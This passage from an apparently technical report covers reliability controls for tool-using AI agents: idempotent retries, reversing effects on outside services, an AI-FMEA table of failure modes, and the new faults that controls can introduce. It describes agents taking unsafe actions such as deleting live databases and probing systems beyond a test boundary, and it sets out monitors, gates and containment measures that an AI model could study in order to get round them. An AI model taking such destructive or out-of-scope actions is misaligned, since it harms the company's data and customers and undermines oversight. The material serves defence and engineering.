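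When the harness retried requests, 53 per cent of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. Giving each request an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the request is repeated, lowered this only to 45 per cent. Three of the 12 services recognised the keys, and those three produced no duplicates. Five services without protection produced one in every trial. Larger models may recover more often, though Sah and colleagues again found a gap between doing the task and recovering from a fault when they tested commercial models. With any model, an automatic retry rule will cause duplicates unless the service can detect repeated requests.

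Jarmak describes a safer approach, which is to record the intended action and a fixed identifier for it before sending the request. If the agent crashes, its replacement reuses that identifier. The service must then return the earlier result or otherwise avoid a second effect. If it can't, someone must find out what happened before anyone tries again. For actions that can wait, a harness can also queue them until a check has approved them all, so that there is nothing to undo if the check fails.

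After an effect has reached another service, the remaining options depend on the kind of effect, which Sah and colleagues class as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. The agent might reverse a change to a setting and compensate for a mistaken charge with a refund, but it can't undo the leak of a password. (Avižienis and colleagues use "compensation" to mean redundancy that masks an error.) A deletion is reversible only if somebody kept a copy, as Railway did for PocketOS.

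Agent researchers have studied this problem relatively little. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found only 27 that offered any form of rollback. It distinguishes between restoring an agent's own state, reversing a partly finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, and reports that the last is even rarer.

### Linking failure modes to signals and controls

Pan and colleagues offer a more compact way to plan controls by adapting failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI systems. Their AI-FMEA lists 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, signals that could reveal it, and suitable controls. It also assigns each mode to one or more of four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. Three of the 12 relate to cases discussed earlier.

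| Failure mode | Typical causes | Signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | Ambiguous procedures, excess permissions, mistaken target, no rollback | Actions outside the task, access to credentials, attempted destructive calls | Minimum permissions, an independent gate, confirmation, rollback |
| Poisoned or outdated memory | A store that never expires entries or resolves conflicts | Reuse of stale entries, repeated unsupported claims | Filters on new entries, expiry, a veto on contradictions, traceable deletion |
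| Failed containment in a test | Reduced safeguards, unintended internet access, overlap with real targets | Traffic across the boundary, changed privileges, probing of live systems | Verified targets, a list of allowed destinations, decoys that reveal intrusion, automatic isolation |

The first row fits the running example well, but it combines several transitions. Excess permissions are a fault and a mistaken target is an error, while the lack of a rollback makes the consequences of the unsafe action worse but doesn't cause it. The controls are mixed too. Minimum permissions remove the fault, a gate prevents the failure, and rollback may limit the loss. A company that adopted the gate and the confirmation could think it had covered most of the row, even though neither would help after a deletion. Adding a column for the transition would solve this.

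Pan and colleagues also recommend matching the response to the severity of the risk. For a minor anomaly, the harness might only log in more detail. For more serious ones, it would pause the agent, ask a person for confirmation, block the action or isolate the whole system. They suggest measuring how many severe actions the controls miss, how many false alarms the controls raise, how long detection and containment take, and what proportion of unsafe actions are stopped before they have any outside effect. The detection and containment times would show whether the company meets the timing condition.

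The table doesn't rate the likelihood or severity of the failure modes, so it can't show which to address first. It also hasn't been tested on an agent that uses tools. The three case studies cover self-driving cars, an image classifier under stress and a simulation of how perception errors spread.

### The faults that controls bring with them

A control can itself fail. Avižienis and colleagues stress that fault-tolerance mechanisms need protection from faults too. They also warn that a mechanism that masks errors without reporting them can hide the gradual loss of the spare components it relies on. For example, if the company's deletion gate blocks a wrong command every week without reporting it, people may not realise that only the gate protects the data.

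Wang and colleagues found a control that caused failures. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent and ended the run. In 25 of these runs, the harness then issued a "final answer" that no agent had written. The collection's existing labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. The filter may have worked as intended, but the harness had no safe way to handle a rejected request.

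The company in the running example would therefore need to analyse each new control in the same way it analysed the agent. The table lists one or more controls for each transition and the faults that each control could introduce.

| Transition | Control | What it needs in order to work | New fault it can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault introduced | Issue a credential that opens only the databases named in the task | A provider that supports narrow credentials, and a correct list of databases | The credential is too narrow, the agent gets stuck, and somebody issues a much broader one to save time |
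| Fault activated | Audit the scope of every credential before the agent uses it | The provider's current permission records, and authority to revoke a credential | The auditor revokes a credential that the backup program depends on |
| Fault activated | Reject any clean-up task that doesn't name its target | Task requests in a fixed format | Staff copy an old list of targets to get past the check |
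| Error spreading | Compare the agent's deletion list with the provider's list of live databases | An up-to-date list that the agent can't edit | The list omits a new live database, and everyone trusts it |
| Failure at the interface | Check the target of each deletion as the command runs, and refuse any outside the task | Control of every route to the provider | The gate breaks down, and an emergency bypass stays open afterwards |
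| Hazard | Keep backups under an authority that the agent can't obtain | Separate credentials, storage and administrators | The company loses the only credential that can restore the backups |
| Hazard becoming a loss | Delay every deletion for 48 hours and alert the person on duty | Somebody who reads the alert in time and can cancel the deletion | Data that a customer has asked the company to erase stays in storage |
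| Loss growing | Restore the bookings from a tested backup | A recent backup, and a record of everything that changed after it | The restore overwrites newer bookings or brings back cancelled ones |
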